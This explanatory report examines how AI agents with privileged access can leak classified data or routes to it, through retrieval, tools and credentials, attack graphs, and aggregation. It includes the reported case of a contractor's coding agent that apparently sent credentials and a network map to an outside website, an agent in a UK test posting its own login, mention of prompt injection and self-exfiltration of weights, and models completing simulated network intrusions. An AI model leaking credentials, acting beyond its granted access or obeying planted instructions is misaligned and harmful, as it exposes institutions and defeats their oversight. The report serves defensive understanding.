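# How AI systems with privileged access can expose classified and strategic information

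## What access do AI systems have, and what counts as exfiltration?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. On its own, it can only reply, drawing on its training and what a user types. Governments and companies have begun to connect models to their internal documents, email, databases and networks, which makes the models far more useful. This gives the models privileged access, meaning permission to read data or operate systems that are closed to the public and to most staff. It also creates a risk that a model will pass protected data to people who have no right to it.

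In security, the narrow meaning of exfiltration is a thief copying files out of a network. A wider definition suits AI systems better. It covers any movement of protected data to a person or system not authorised to have it, whether the cause is an attack, the model's own action or a mistake. The disclosure may include the data itself, such as a war plan or an unreleased product design. It may also include an access pathway, which is a usable route to the data, such as a network map, a password, a software flaw or the name of the administrator who controls access. A working password can expose more than a single stolen document because whoever has it can return for other files.

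### From language model to agent

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read files, run code, send requests and take a series of steps toward a goal. A developer can build one by writing an ordinary program around the model. The program lists the available tools in the model's input, such as tools for searching the file store, opening a document or sending an email. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit the developer set.

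Suppose a logistics officer asks an agent to list late shipments and send the list to a colleague. The model outputs a search request, and the program returns twenty file names. The model requests one of the files, a spreadsheet, then picks out the late shipments, writes an email and calls the mail tool. No human reviews any step between the officer's request and the sent email unless the developer built in a pause for approval.

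In that loop, the model reads a single stream of text containing the officer's request, the spreadsheet, and whatever a supplier typed into the spreadsheet's comments column. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider plants text that the model then follows as an instruction. The accounts and digital keys that the surrounding program uses determine what the model can reach, so a mediocre model running under an administrator's account can expose more than an excellent one with no account.

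Protected data reaches a model by four routes, and the most straightforward is user input, when people paste in text or upload files. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which announced that the company would supply its chatbot to the US military, includes procurement papers and internal reports among its examples of the work staff would bring. The military's platform keeps persistent chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), so pasted text is stored in a second place that has to be protected.

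In retrieval, when a user asks a question, a search program finds matching passages in a collection of documents and copies them into the model's input, and the model composes its answer from them. The model does not change, so an administrator who removes a document from the collection also removes it from future searches. If the search program checks which documents the user may open, the answer should stay within that user's permissions, but if it runs under an account that can open every document, anyone who can question the model can draw on the whole collection.

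When a model has tools and credentials, its output determines which files the program opens and which systems it contacts. A credential, such as a password, key or temporary token, proves to a computer that a request is legitimate. Some of this work is meant to produce a list of ways into a system. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models to scan computer environments for exploitable vulnerabilities. Their memorandum comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

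Unlike the other routes, training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Once data has shaped the weights, nobody can restrict it with an access list or simply delete it, as they could a file. Whether models are trained on defence data varies. Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data in its own environment and that OpenAI does not train models on that data. Pistillo and colleagues, however, cite an account of defence data being used for fine-tuning, a later round of training that adapts a finished model to particular work.

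### How the US government grades its secrets

The United States sorts classified information into three levels, as the German broadcaster DW explains in its coverage of the military's AI contracts. Executive Order 13526, which has governed the system since 2009, defines each level by the harm that officials could expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

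To see classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level and a need to know, which means that their task requires the information. Some material is also held in compartments, which are open only to people the government has specifically admitted. Two officers with Top Secret clearances may therefore have no right to read each other's files. Special Access Programs, which protect things like unacknowledged weapons projects, work the same way but have stricter entry rules.

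Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government does not classify but must protect and review before release. It includes export-controlled technical data and many personnel records. CUI matters because an adversary can learn a good deal from maintenance schedules and supply orders.

Cloud systems have a separate security scale, the Defense Information Systems Agency's Impact Levels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive unclassified data, including CUI. IL6 covers data up to Secret, and IL7 covers more highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

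An IL6 rating permits a system to hold Secret data, but it does not determine which people or models on that system may read a given Secret file. Need-to-know rules and compartments have to control that access. Both were designed for human readers who hold one post and read a limited number of documents, whereas a model with a search tool can go through a whole archive to answer one question.

### How much access models already have

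The US military offers the best-documented case. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, opened a platform called GenAI.mil for its staff on 9 December 2025. It launched with a government version of Google's Gemini model. The department advertised retrieval and grounding in Google Search, and said every tool was certified for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5). Versions of xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the platform on 31 August 2026 with the same accreditation. The department listed the core features of the ChatGPT service as chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are configurations of the chatbot saved for particular jobs.

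Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, the department had registered more than 1.7 million unique users among its more than 3 million personnel. That total includes people who tried the platform once, so frequent use is a better measure. On 22 September, deputy undersecretary James Mazol said that about half a million people seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

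Two days later, a senior official claimed a higher number, more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used a platform, so the figures conflict. Mazol may have repeated the August total, which was three weeks old by then, or the two officials may count users differently. The 1.7 million figure is safer because the department formally published and defined it.

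The number of users is a poor guide to how much data the models receive. In May 2026, CDO Magazine reported official figures of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, an average of about 44 prompts per person over five months, which is light use for most people. The document collections are a better guide. In June, the Department of War was connecting GenAI.mil to the holdings of GAMECHANGER, a search engine with more than 50,000 defence policy documents.

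The number of true agents working inside the department is harder to establish. In April, a senior official said staff had made 100,000 agents with GenAI.mil. The Department of War's 1 May release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, put the number in the hundreds of thousands, and Pistillo and colleagues add that these agents may operate at IL5, on the department's most sensitive unclassified data. But in September, an unnamed US official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) could not build agents or connect other software to GenAI.mil, and complained, "I can't have GenAI.mil inside my inbox."

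Both accounts can be true. Permissions may differ between commands, and in July the department's GenAI.mil task force was training Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents. Many of the official "agents" are also probably saved instructions with a few documents attached, which cannot send a message or log in to another system. If so, their main exposure comes through user input and retrieval, and the large totals overstate how many models can act by themselves.

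AI systems had access to classified networks before the recent announcements. Anthropic's models were already deeply embedded in military systems when the company and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Michael told reporters that by 10 September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers. The work on Maven, a Palantir system that supports targeting and other operations, had moved months earlier. Vincent notes that the Pentagon uses commercial frontier models in both classified and unclassified systems.

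The 1 May release expanded the list to eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All agreed to deploy on IL6 and IL7 networks. In June, Pistillo and colleagues described models as already deployed at both levels, but the release supports only an agreement to deploy. In late September, Mazol still used the future tense about spreading frontier models to the department's Secret and Top Secret networks and its Special Access Programs. Commercial models do run on classified data, but the public record does not establish how many people use them there or how many files the models can open.

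US defence policy is clearly moving toward wider data sharing. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave every service and component 30 days to submit catalogues of their data to the department's chief AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). His order extended to intelligence data. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," Hegseth said in a speech that Lopez summarised in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. There is a reasonable case for this, since analysts can't use data they can't find. But some of what looks like hoarding to an institution's leaders is the deliberate restriction of information to people who need to know it.

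Companies have gone further in one respect, because the inbox access that the Pentagon official missed is an ordinary commercial product. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft sells to businesses, answers an employee's questions using the emails, chats, calendars and documents that the employee already has permission to open. But many firms have files, such as a salary spreadsheet, that somebody once shared with the entire company and then forgot. An assistant that searches everything for each question will find them. The permissions were wrong before the assistant arrived, but the error went unnoticed because nobody knew what to search for.

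### Leaks, spills and stolen models

US defence rules define unauthorised disclosure as the communication or physical transfer of classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI) to an unauthorised recipient. The definition covers both deliberate and accidental disclosures, whatever the recipient's nationality. A leak is a deliberate disclosure. The Pentagon's security training centre uses the word only for disclosures to the media, but a wider sense that includes any unauthorised recipient fits AI systems better, since an agent could as easily write to a regulator or post to a public website. A spill is accidental, and security staff use the word especially for classified material that ends up on a system not approved to hold it.

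Two human cases show the range of what counts as exfiltration. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, leaked classified files that she was authorised to access to WikiLeaks. Harold Martin, a contractor, took highly classified material home and kept it in his house and car. This was exfiltration whether or not anyone else read the material, because it had left the places authorised to hold it.

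Whether a model can intend anything is debatable, but an investigator can use the record of its steps to decide whether to treat a disclosure as deliberate. The event resembles a leak if the input made clear that the recipient was not authorised and the model sent the file anyway, and a spill if the model attached the wrong file. Planted instructions make an event harder to classify, because the intent belongs to the outsider who wrote them.

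Users can cause spills without any malfunction. An officer who pastes a paragraph from a Secret report into an IL5 chatbot has caused one, even if no adversary ever sees the text. The paragraph is now in a chat history, and perhaps in logs and backups, on a system built for less sensitive material, and somebody has to find and erase each copy.

Disclosure can also happen without any data leaving the institution. An analyst on a Secret network might ask a model about a region and receive a summary that draws on a compartment the analyst isn't authorized to access. Monitoring at the network's perimeter won't detect this, and the analyst's clearance for the network is valid. The summary may also lack the original pages' markings, so the analyst may repeat it without realizing it is restricted. Similarly, a company's AI assistant might reveal a planned merger to an employee who isn't supposed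 to know about it. These internal disclosures are easy to underrate because most people think of exfiltration as data leaving an institution.

Stealing a model's weights is a different problem from using the model to steal information. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards, but does not get the files the model could look up, because those stay in the institution's storage. The two problems are sometimes confused because "exfiltration" is used for both, and researchers call a model's attempt to copy its own weights elsewhere "self-exfiltration." They also involve very different amounts of data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so a limit on outgoing traffic can slow the copying or make it conspicuous, whereas a twelve-character password takes up twelve bytes and fits in any sentence. The two problems overlap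 only when an institution has trained a model on protected data, because the stolen weights may then contain some of that data.

Protected data can reach the outside world through a model only if the model can access the data and there is some form of egress, meaning a channel by which data can leave the system, such as a web request, an email, a file, or even a link displayed on a screen. Internal disclosure requires less, because showing the answer on the user's screen is enough. Other conditions depend on the cause of the disclosure.

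| Way out | What it needs in order to happen |
|---|---|
| An outsider's attack | A place to plant text that the model will read, or a stolen account; protected data within the model's reach; a channel back to the attacker |
| The model's own action | Protected data within reach; a tool that can send, post or copy; a model that departs from what its operators intended, or errs, with no attacker involved |
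| User error | A person with legitimate access; a system that accepts material above its rating, or that shows answers to people without a need to know |
| Training | Protected data in the training set; weights that retain some of it; someone without authorisation for that data who can question the model or copy its weights |

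## How can a model reveal the route to a secret without revealing the secret?

Suppose an employee asks an agent why last night's backup failed. The agent searches the logs and maintenance tickets. It replies that a missile programme's file server copies its contents every night to a storage machine in another building, and that the job failed because an administrator changed the password of the account that runs it. The reply includes the new password so that the employee can restart the job.

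The reply gives anyone who obtains it an access pathway to the files: where a second copy is stored, which account can read it and how to log in as that account. A filter that checks output for weapons data would let the reply pass because it contains nothing about how the missile works.

Executive Order 13526 lists the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security among the subjects that US officials may classify. But the people who write maintenance tickets and setup guides are trying to keep machines running, and they may not think to add classification markings.

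### What a pathway consists of

An intruder who wants a protected file has to know roughly six things, and an institution's own records usually contain most of them.

| Part of the pathway | Where a model may come across it | What ends its usefulness to an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Network layout: which machines can contact which | Diagrams, configuration files, support tickets | Rebuilding part of the network, which can take months or years |
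| Credentials | Scripts, chat messages, settings files, users who hand them over | Replacing them, which takes minutes once somebody knows they have leaked |
| Where files are stored | Search results, folder listings, backup schedules | Moving the files and every copy |
| Who holds permissions | Staff directories, access lists, approval emails | Changing the person's role or access |
| Unpatched flaws | Scan reports, software inventories, source code | Installing the fix on every affected machine |
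| How code moves from open to closed networks | Release procedures, build scripts | Changing the procedure |

A model can learn the route to a secret by reading internal documents. Institutions write down how their systems work so that new staff can use them, and retrieval will fetch a network diagram as readily as a holiday policy. An agent can also learn by testing. With a login, it can list folders, contact other machines and record which requests succeed. If the error message for a forbidden file differs from the one for a missing file, the agent's record will also show that the forbidden file exists. Agents do this in ordinary work because they get past obstacles by trying a step and reading the error.

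Documents may be years out of date, while a test reveals a system's current state. But testing leaves traces in logs, so defenders have some chance of noticing it, whereas reading a diagram looks like normal use.

Credentials take the least skill to exploit. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Agents can also expose credentials themselves. In one British test, an agent publicly posted its own account login so that other agents could reuse it (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

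The movement of code is probably the least familiar item in the table. Institutions normally keep classified networks separate from the internet, but developers may write and test the software for those networks on an open one. After a review, staff carry it across. A route into an isolated network can therefore begin on a machine that holds no classified information.

### Attack graphs and the value of a partial leak

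Security specialists combine these facts in an attack graph. Each machine or account is a node. An edge runs from one node to another if someone who controls the first might be able to take control of the second. The edge may represent a software flaw, a stored password, or a permission an administrator granted on purpose. An attack path is a chain of edges from a place where an intruder can start, such as an employee's laptop, to a target, such as an archive.

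The graph is useful because a risk may not be visible in any single setting. Suppose the help desk can reset the password of any ordinary staff account. One of those accounts belongs to an engineer who manages the backup server, which can read the archive. Each permission has a sensible reason, but together they let anyone who takes over a help-desk account read the archive. Kohler (2026) argues in *What the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report reveals about AI* that defenders need a graph to find such paths. Kohler works for SpecterOps, which sells software that draws these graphs, but the help-desk example doesn't depend on any particular product.

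A defender with a graph can look for choke points, which are nodes that many paths share. If fifty accounts lead to one server, and forty archives can be reached from it, that server lies on 2,000 routes, and securing it closes all of them. An attacker with the same graph can go straight to that server. Drawing the graph used to take skilled people a long time, but *The FBI ARTEX Advisory and the Paths to Your Critical Systems* (Kohler, 2026) describes AI agents mapping the paths through accounts and permissions within hours. If a security team keeps its own graph in a folder its AI assistant can search, an intruder with access to the assistant could get the graph without doing any mapping.

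A made-up example shows how much a partial leak can help. Assume that an intruder has to complete four steps to reach an archive, that each step works half the time, and that the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of completing all four is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%

Now suppose that a model leaks a network map and a password, and that these make two of the steps certain. The chance becomes:

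1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%

The leak contained no part of the archive, but it made the archive four times as likely to be lost. Removing a hard step helps an intruder more than removing an easy one. If each of the two steps that the leak removed had worked only one time in ten, the leak would have made the intruder a hundred times as likely to succeed.

In real networks the steps are rarely independent. An institution that patches slowly probably also reuses passwords and grants permissions too freely, so an intruder who gets through the first step is more likely to get through the next. Suppose that half of all networks are badly kept, and each step there works 90% of the time, while the other half are well kept and each step works 10% of the time. The average for a single step is still 50%, but an intruder who picks a network at random completes all four steps about 33% of the time,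 because an attempt on a badly kept network succeeds about 66% of the time. The leak raises the overall rate to 41%, a much smaller gain than when the steps are independent.

That average combines two very different results. The leak raises the intruder's chance from about 66% to 81% on the badly kept network, and from 0.01% to 1% on the well-kept one. In relative terms, a leaked map and password do the most harm to the institutions that have put the most effort into security, which are also likely to hold the most valuable secrets.

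Detection breaks the independence assumption in the other direction, making later steps harder. If the second step sets off an alarm, defenders may close the route before the third. Retries raise the chance of success. Ten independent attempts at 6.25% succeed at least once about 48% of the time, and ten at 25% about 94% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a step that was blocked on the first try stays blocked on the second, and a failed attempt may alert somebody. The four-step calculation also covers only one route, whereas a map may reveal a dozen. The figures are best treated as an illustration of how a leak works, not as an estimate for any actual network.

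### The Claude agent on a Pentagon network

In a case WIRED reported on 29 October 2026, an AI agent appears to have disclosed both a map and a set of credentials. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises WIRED's account, which relies on unnamed sources. An employee of the consulting firm Accenture, working as a Pentagon contractor, connected a sensitive defence system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information. It runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet under heavy security.

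According to one of WIRED's sources, the contractor gave the agent their own login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers. Those credentials gave the agent administrative access and let it get around the normal login controls. It wrote code and saved it to the system on the contractor's behalf.

The agent also needed the internet to do its work. While working, it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website, which WIRED chose not to identify. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already rated the site high risk because attackers could use a flaw there to make a coding agent steal credentials. Such an attack would be a prompt injection, but WIRED's account does not show that anybody used the flaw in this case. If the sources are right, a legitimate user supplied the access and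 the agent sent the information out while trying to finish a job, so no attacker had to be involved.

The agent ran for two months before anyone discovered it, according to *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a summary of WIRED's report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网. One source did not know what happened to the information afterwards, or whether the website kept it. WIRED's reporting contains no evidence that hackers entered any classified system.

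The experts WIRED interviewed were still worried about classified systems, partly because of how code reaches them. Some tools are tested on NIPRNet before staff install them on isolated networks that handle Secret or Top Secret data. Someone with the leaked credentials could add a hidden function to code during testing, and if reviewers missed it, the code would arrive on the closed network with official approval. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, pointed out that the government's automated code checks look for mistakes and may miss a function planted deliberately. Agents also write code much faster than people can review it. Williams's second worry was that combining unclassified records can reveal classified information.

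That route has several uncertain steps. The credentials would have to reach a hostile party while they still worked, the altered code would have to pass review, and staff would have to choose that code for transfer. An intruder who wanted to steal data would then need a way to get it out of an isolated network, although sabotage would not require one. The leak is still dangerous because an administrator's login would get an intruder past some of the hardest steps on the way in, and stopping the remaining steps depends on reviewers noticing something they have no particular reason to look for.

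Constantin notes that federal contractors and Defense Department staff have 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident. According to WIRED's sources, Accenture initially made no report to the government, and its employees did not consider the matter serious or urgent. The founder of Hunter Strategy, a Washington IT consultancy, told WIRED that the events described would have to be reported, but that contractors face conflicting pressures because they must deliver quickly and cheaply and can lose the contract if they admit an incident. 凤凰网 puts Accenture's current federal contracts at more than $3.5 billion, including nearly $605 million from the Defense Department.

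Full compliance with the reporting rule would have helped only a little. Defence contractors have 72 hours to report an incident after they discover it. If this agent ran unnoticed for two months, a report made at the deadline would have reached the government two months and three days after the start. Administrators can replace a stolen password within minutes, but only if they know about the theft, so the two months before discovery matter more than the three days allowed for reporting.

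An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. The company did not say who carried out the investigation. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Other outlets, including Bot Mutiny in *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), repeat WIRED's reporting and so do not confirm it independently.

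The two accounts are hard to reconcile because Accenture did not specify in its denial which facts are wrong. It might deny that the agent ever had access, or it might accept most of the story and dispute that anything sensitive left the network. WIRED wrote only that the agent "appears" to have sent the data. The allegation is detailed and plausible, but no public technical evidence supports it. The story is easier to believe because the events would not have required an unusual model or a clever attack.

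### What is known about the NSA's tests of Claude Mythos

The agent in the Accenture case received its credentials from a person. A more capable model can also find undocumented ways into a system. In 2026, US intelligence agencies tested this on their own classified systems using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic restricts access to it because of the harm it could do if misused.

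The public first heard about the tests from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. Warner said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the tests under Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure critical software. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in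 that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

In attack-graph terms, the official described edges and Warner described complete paths. A tester can find a flaw in a server without being able to use it, because another control blocks the way or the exploit would take days of further work. Even a usable flaw may lead only to a machine with nothing important on it. Warner was passing on what a general had said, and the difference between finding a flaw and breaking in can easily get lost in a briefing. But the official had an obvious reason to make the result sound less alarming. In both accounts, the model found real flaws in very sensitive systems within hours, and that much is reasonably safe to believe.

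Outside experts have questioned how unusual the model is. In June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly use other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. The letter was not about the classified tests, but if the signatories are right, the tests are more worrying, because a foreign intelligence service could find some of the same flaws without Mythos.

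The government has not published which systems the agencies tested or how many, so "almost all" could mean five systems or five hundred. A classified system may be anything from food-ordering software on a Secret network to the archive of a compartment. It is also unknown whether the model started inside the networks. An intruder usually has to get onto an isolated network first, and a test that starts inside skips that barrier. There is also no public record of whether the agencies confirmed the flaws by exploiting them, how serious the flaws were, or how many remain open. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full answer would amount to a list of routes into classified systems. A count of how many flaws the agencies have fixed would help an adversary much less, and it would let Congress judge whether the problem is shrinking.

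### The UK's simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much more about its tests because it runs them on simulated networks that it builds for the purpose, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI says these contain machines, services and vulnerabilities, arranged in chains that begin after an intruder has gained access.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an institute range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes).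 Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected more computing to improve it further.

Those results can be compared with the four-step example. If all 32 steps had been independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would mean that each step worked about 96% of the time, and an average run would have completed about 18 steps. The actual average of 22 would fit a chain with a few hard steps near the end, although ten runs are too few to establish that. If real networks are like this, the damage from a leak depends heavily on which fact leaks. A password that gets past a late, difficult step helps an intruder far more than one for a machine the model would have taken over anyway.

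On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest range to date. Zero Energy simulates a hardened company network with no planted way in. The institute spent five months on it and built it with SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

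| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models come from OpenAI. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to the institute, the two successful models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

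The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block requests for cyberattacks, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network during the runs, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Even so, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is too large for these conditions to explain.

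If a model can work out a route through a hardened network for $168, a leaked map is valuable mainly when defenders are watching the network. Searching for a route means contacting many machines and making many failed attempts. Those failures had no consequences on Zero Energy, but they reveal an intruder on a network with alert defenders. Somebody with an accurate map and a working password can skip most of the searching and look like an ordinary user.

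The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent its own teams to attack two critical infrastructure organisations, with permission, and gained control of the central account system at both. Only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion, as The Hacker News reported in *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two cases cannot show how many institutions have alert defenders, but they suggest that some important networks, like Zero Energy, have nobody who responds. On those networks, a capable model would not need a leak.

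### Who should hold a list of flaws?

An authorised security test is meant to make a network safer, but it first produces a document that explains how to break in. This document is more useful to an intruder than most stolen files, because the testers have already discarded the ideas that don't work and may have ranked the rest by seriousness. If the flaws are in a widely used product, the list also applies to every other institution that runs it. A foreign intelligence service with a list of flaws in classified systems could read secrets until the flaws were fixed, and in a war it could disrupt those systems when it chose.

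Governments have already lost material of this kind. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers widely attribute to the NSA. Within weeks, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix about two months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it. A list of flaws can therefore stay dangerous well after fixes are available.

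AI models make such lists longer. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in November that flaws institutions have tolerated for years can now be found and exploited at an unprecedented scale. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, and that the project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Administrators still have to install each fix, and on a classified network somebody has to carry it across and test it first. If models find flaws faster than administrators can install fixes, the list of unfixed flaws grows, and its theft does more harm.

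Unlike a flaw in a product, an overly broad permission or a reused password exists only on the network where the testers found it. Nobody outside the institution needs to know about it, and the details are safest with the small team responsible for that network, under rules at least as strict as those for the data the network protects. The people who make repairs can receive the details of one flaw at a time. Auditors and legislators usually need to know only how many flaws are open, how serious they are and how old they are.

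A flaw in a commercial product is different because only the supplier can fix it properly, and other institutions are exposed until it does. The supplier needs the technical details, but it does not need to know which classified system the testers were examining. In May, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, argued for using Mythos well beyond the military. According to Defense One (2026), he wanted to find flaws in the systems of rural hospitals and wastewater plants, as well as the government's, "to patch them before adversaries get the same ability". That is a good reason to tell suppliers about flaws quickly, but it does little to justify circulating a complete list.

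The NSA has a reason not to tell suppliers about flaws in their products. It collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting US systems, and a flaw in a product Americans use may also give it a way into a foreign network. US agencies decide together whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it secret, under a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only if others are unlikely to find it soon. The experts' letter about Mythos weakens that assumption, because if one model can find a flaw in hours, another model can probably find it too. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger than it was when finding a flaw took a specialist months.

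Strict secrecy also makes weaknesses harder to fix. If only five people may see the list, nothing can be repaired until they act, and a second agency with the same misconfigured software may never hear about the problem. An institution can reduce this difficulty by circulating the fix without the finding. An instruction to change a setting on every server by Friday reveals less than a report on what an intruder could do with that setting, although a careful reader may still work out the reason.

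The company that supplies the model is the easiest holder of this information to overlook. A testing agent's log records every step it took, including the failed ones, so a copy of the log is as sensitive as the final report. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may have that copy. The institution can avoid this by running the model inside its own network. It can also require the developer by contract to keep no logs, but then it has to trust the developer to comply. Contractors are another weak point. In April, unauthorised users reached Mythos through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). A report held by a contractor could be exposed in the same way, since even access to a closely restricted model was not secure.

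Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the US cybersecurity agency, warned in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that an authorised test of federal systems could go wrong and spread to a neighbouring system. Even after a successful test, the testing agent has working credentials and an up-to-date map of the systems in its input. An institution should give the agent accounts created only for the test, cancel them on the last day, and replace any other password that appears in the agent's logs.

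## Can records that are harmless one by one add up to a secret?

Former NSA hacker Jake Williams's second worry about the Accenture case was that unclassified records can combine into something classified, a risk that exists even without a stolen password. He gave the example of hazardous materials, according to 凤凰网. One record lists where the materials are, and another describes weaknesses in the buildings that store them. Each may be unclassified on its own, but anyone who has both can work out which dangerous stockpiles are easiest to reach.

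This is aggregation, also called the mosaic effect, in which items that are not sensitive individually reveal sensitive information when combined. Officials usually give a document the same marking as its most sensitive part, so a report with one Secret paragraph and one unclassified paragraph is marked Secret. This rule assumes that a combination is never more sensitive than its most sensitive part, which is false in Williams's example.

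### Mosaics in US secrecy law

Intelligence analysts piece together fragments of information, so they expect their rivals to do the same. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traced how US agencies turned this expectation into a legal argument. The Act lets anyone request government records, but an agency can argue for withholding a harmless-looking document because an adversary might combine it with others to uncover a secret.

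The Supreme Court accepted a version of this idea in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions that had worked on its MKULTRA behaviour-control experiments. The Court reasoned that a fact that looks trivial to the uninformed may be "of great moment to one who has a broad view". The emptywheel blog post *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* points out that a federal appeals court repeated the line in a 2010 case about police tracking.

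Classification rules contain the same idea, called classification by compilation. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the standard for classification and that the items do not reveal separately. This wording comes from a 2003 order. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, quoted it when reporting that the Navy had told its classifiers to give compilations more attention. Executive Order 13526 keeps the same test.

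The rule works only if an official with the power to classify looks at the compilation. That was a fair assumption when a compilation was a report that took weeks to write. A chatbot's answer is also a compilation, but the user reads it before any official does.

### The inference problem in databases

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to let people query a database without seeing all of it. *Secure Databases* (1979) defined the problem with two sets. UNKNOWN holds the facts a user may not learn, and KNOWN holds what the user already knows, including facts learned outside the database. Each permitted answer adds to KNOWN, and security fails as soon as the two sets share a fact.

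Suppose a payroll system doesn't show individual salaries but does give the total for any group of ten or more people. A user asks for the total for an office of twelve, then for the total for everyone in that office except the one person hired in March. Both groups are large enough, and subtracting the second total from the first gives the new employee's salary. To catch this, the system has to keep a log of each user's queries, and even then the log won't include what a user learned from a colleague.

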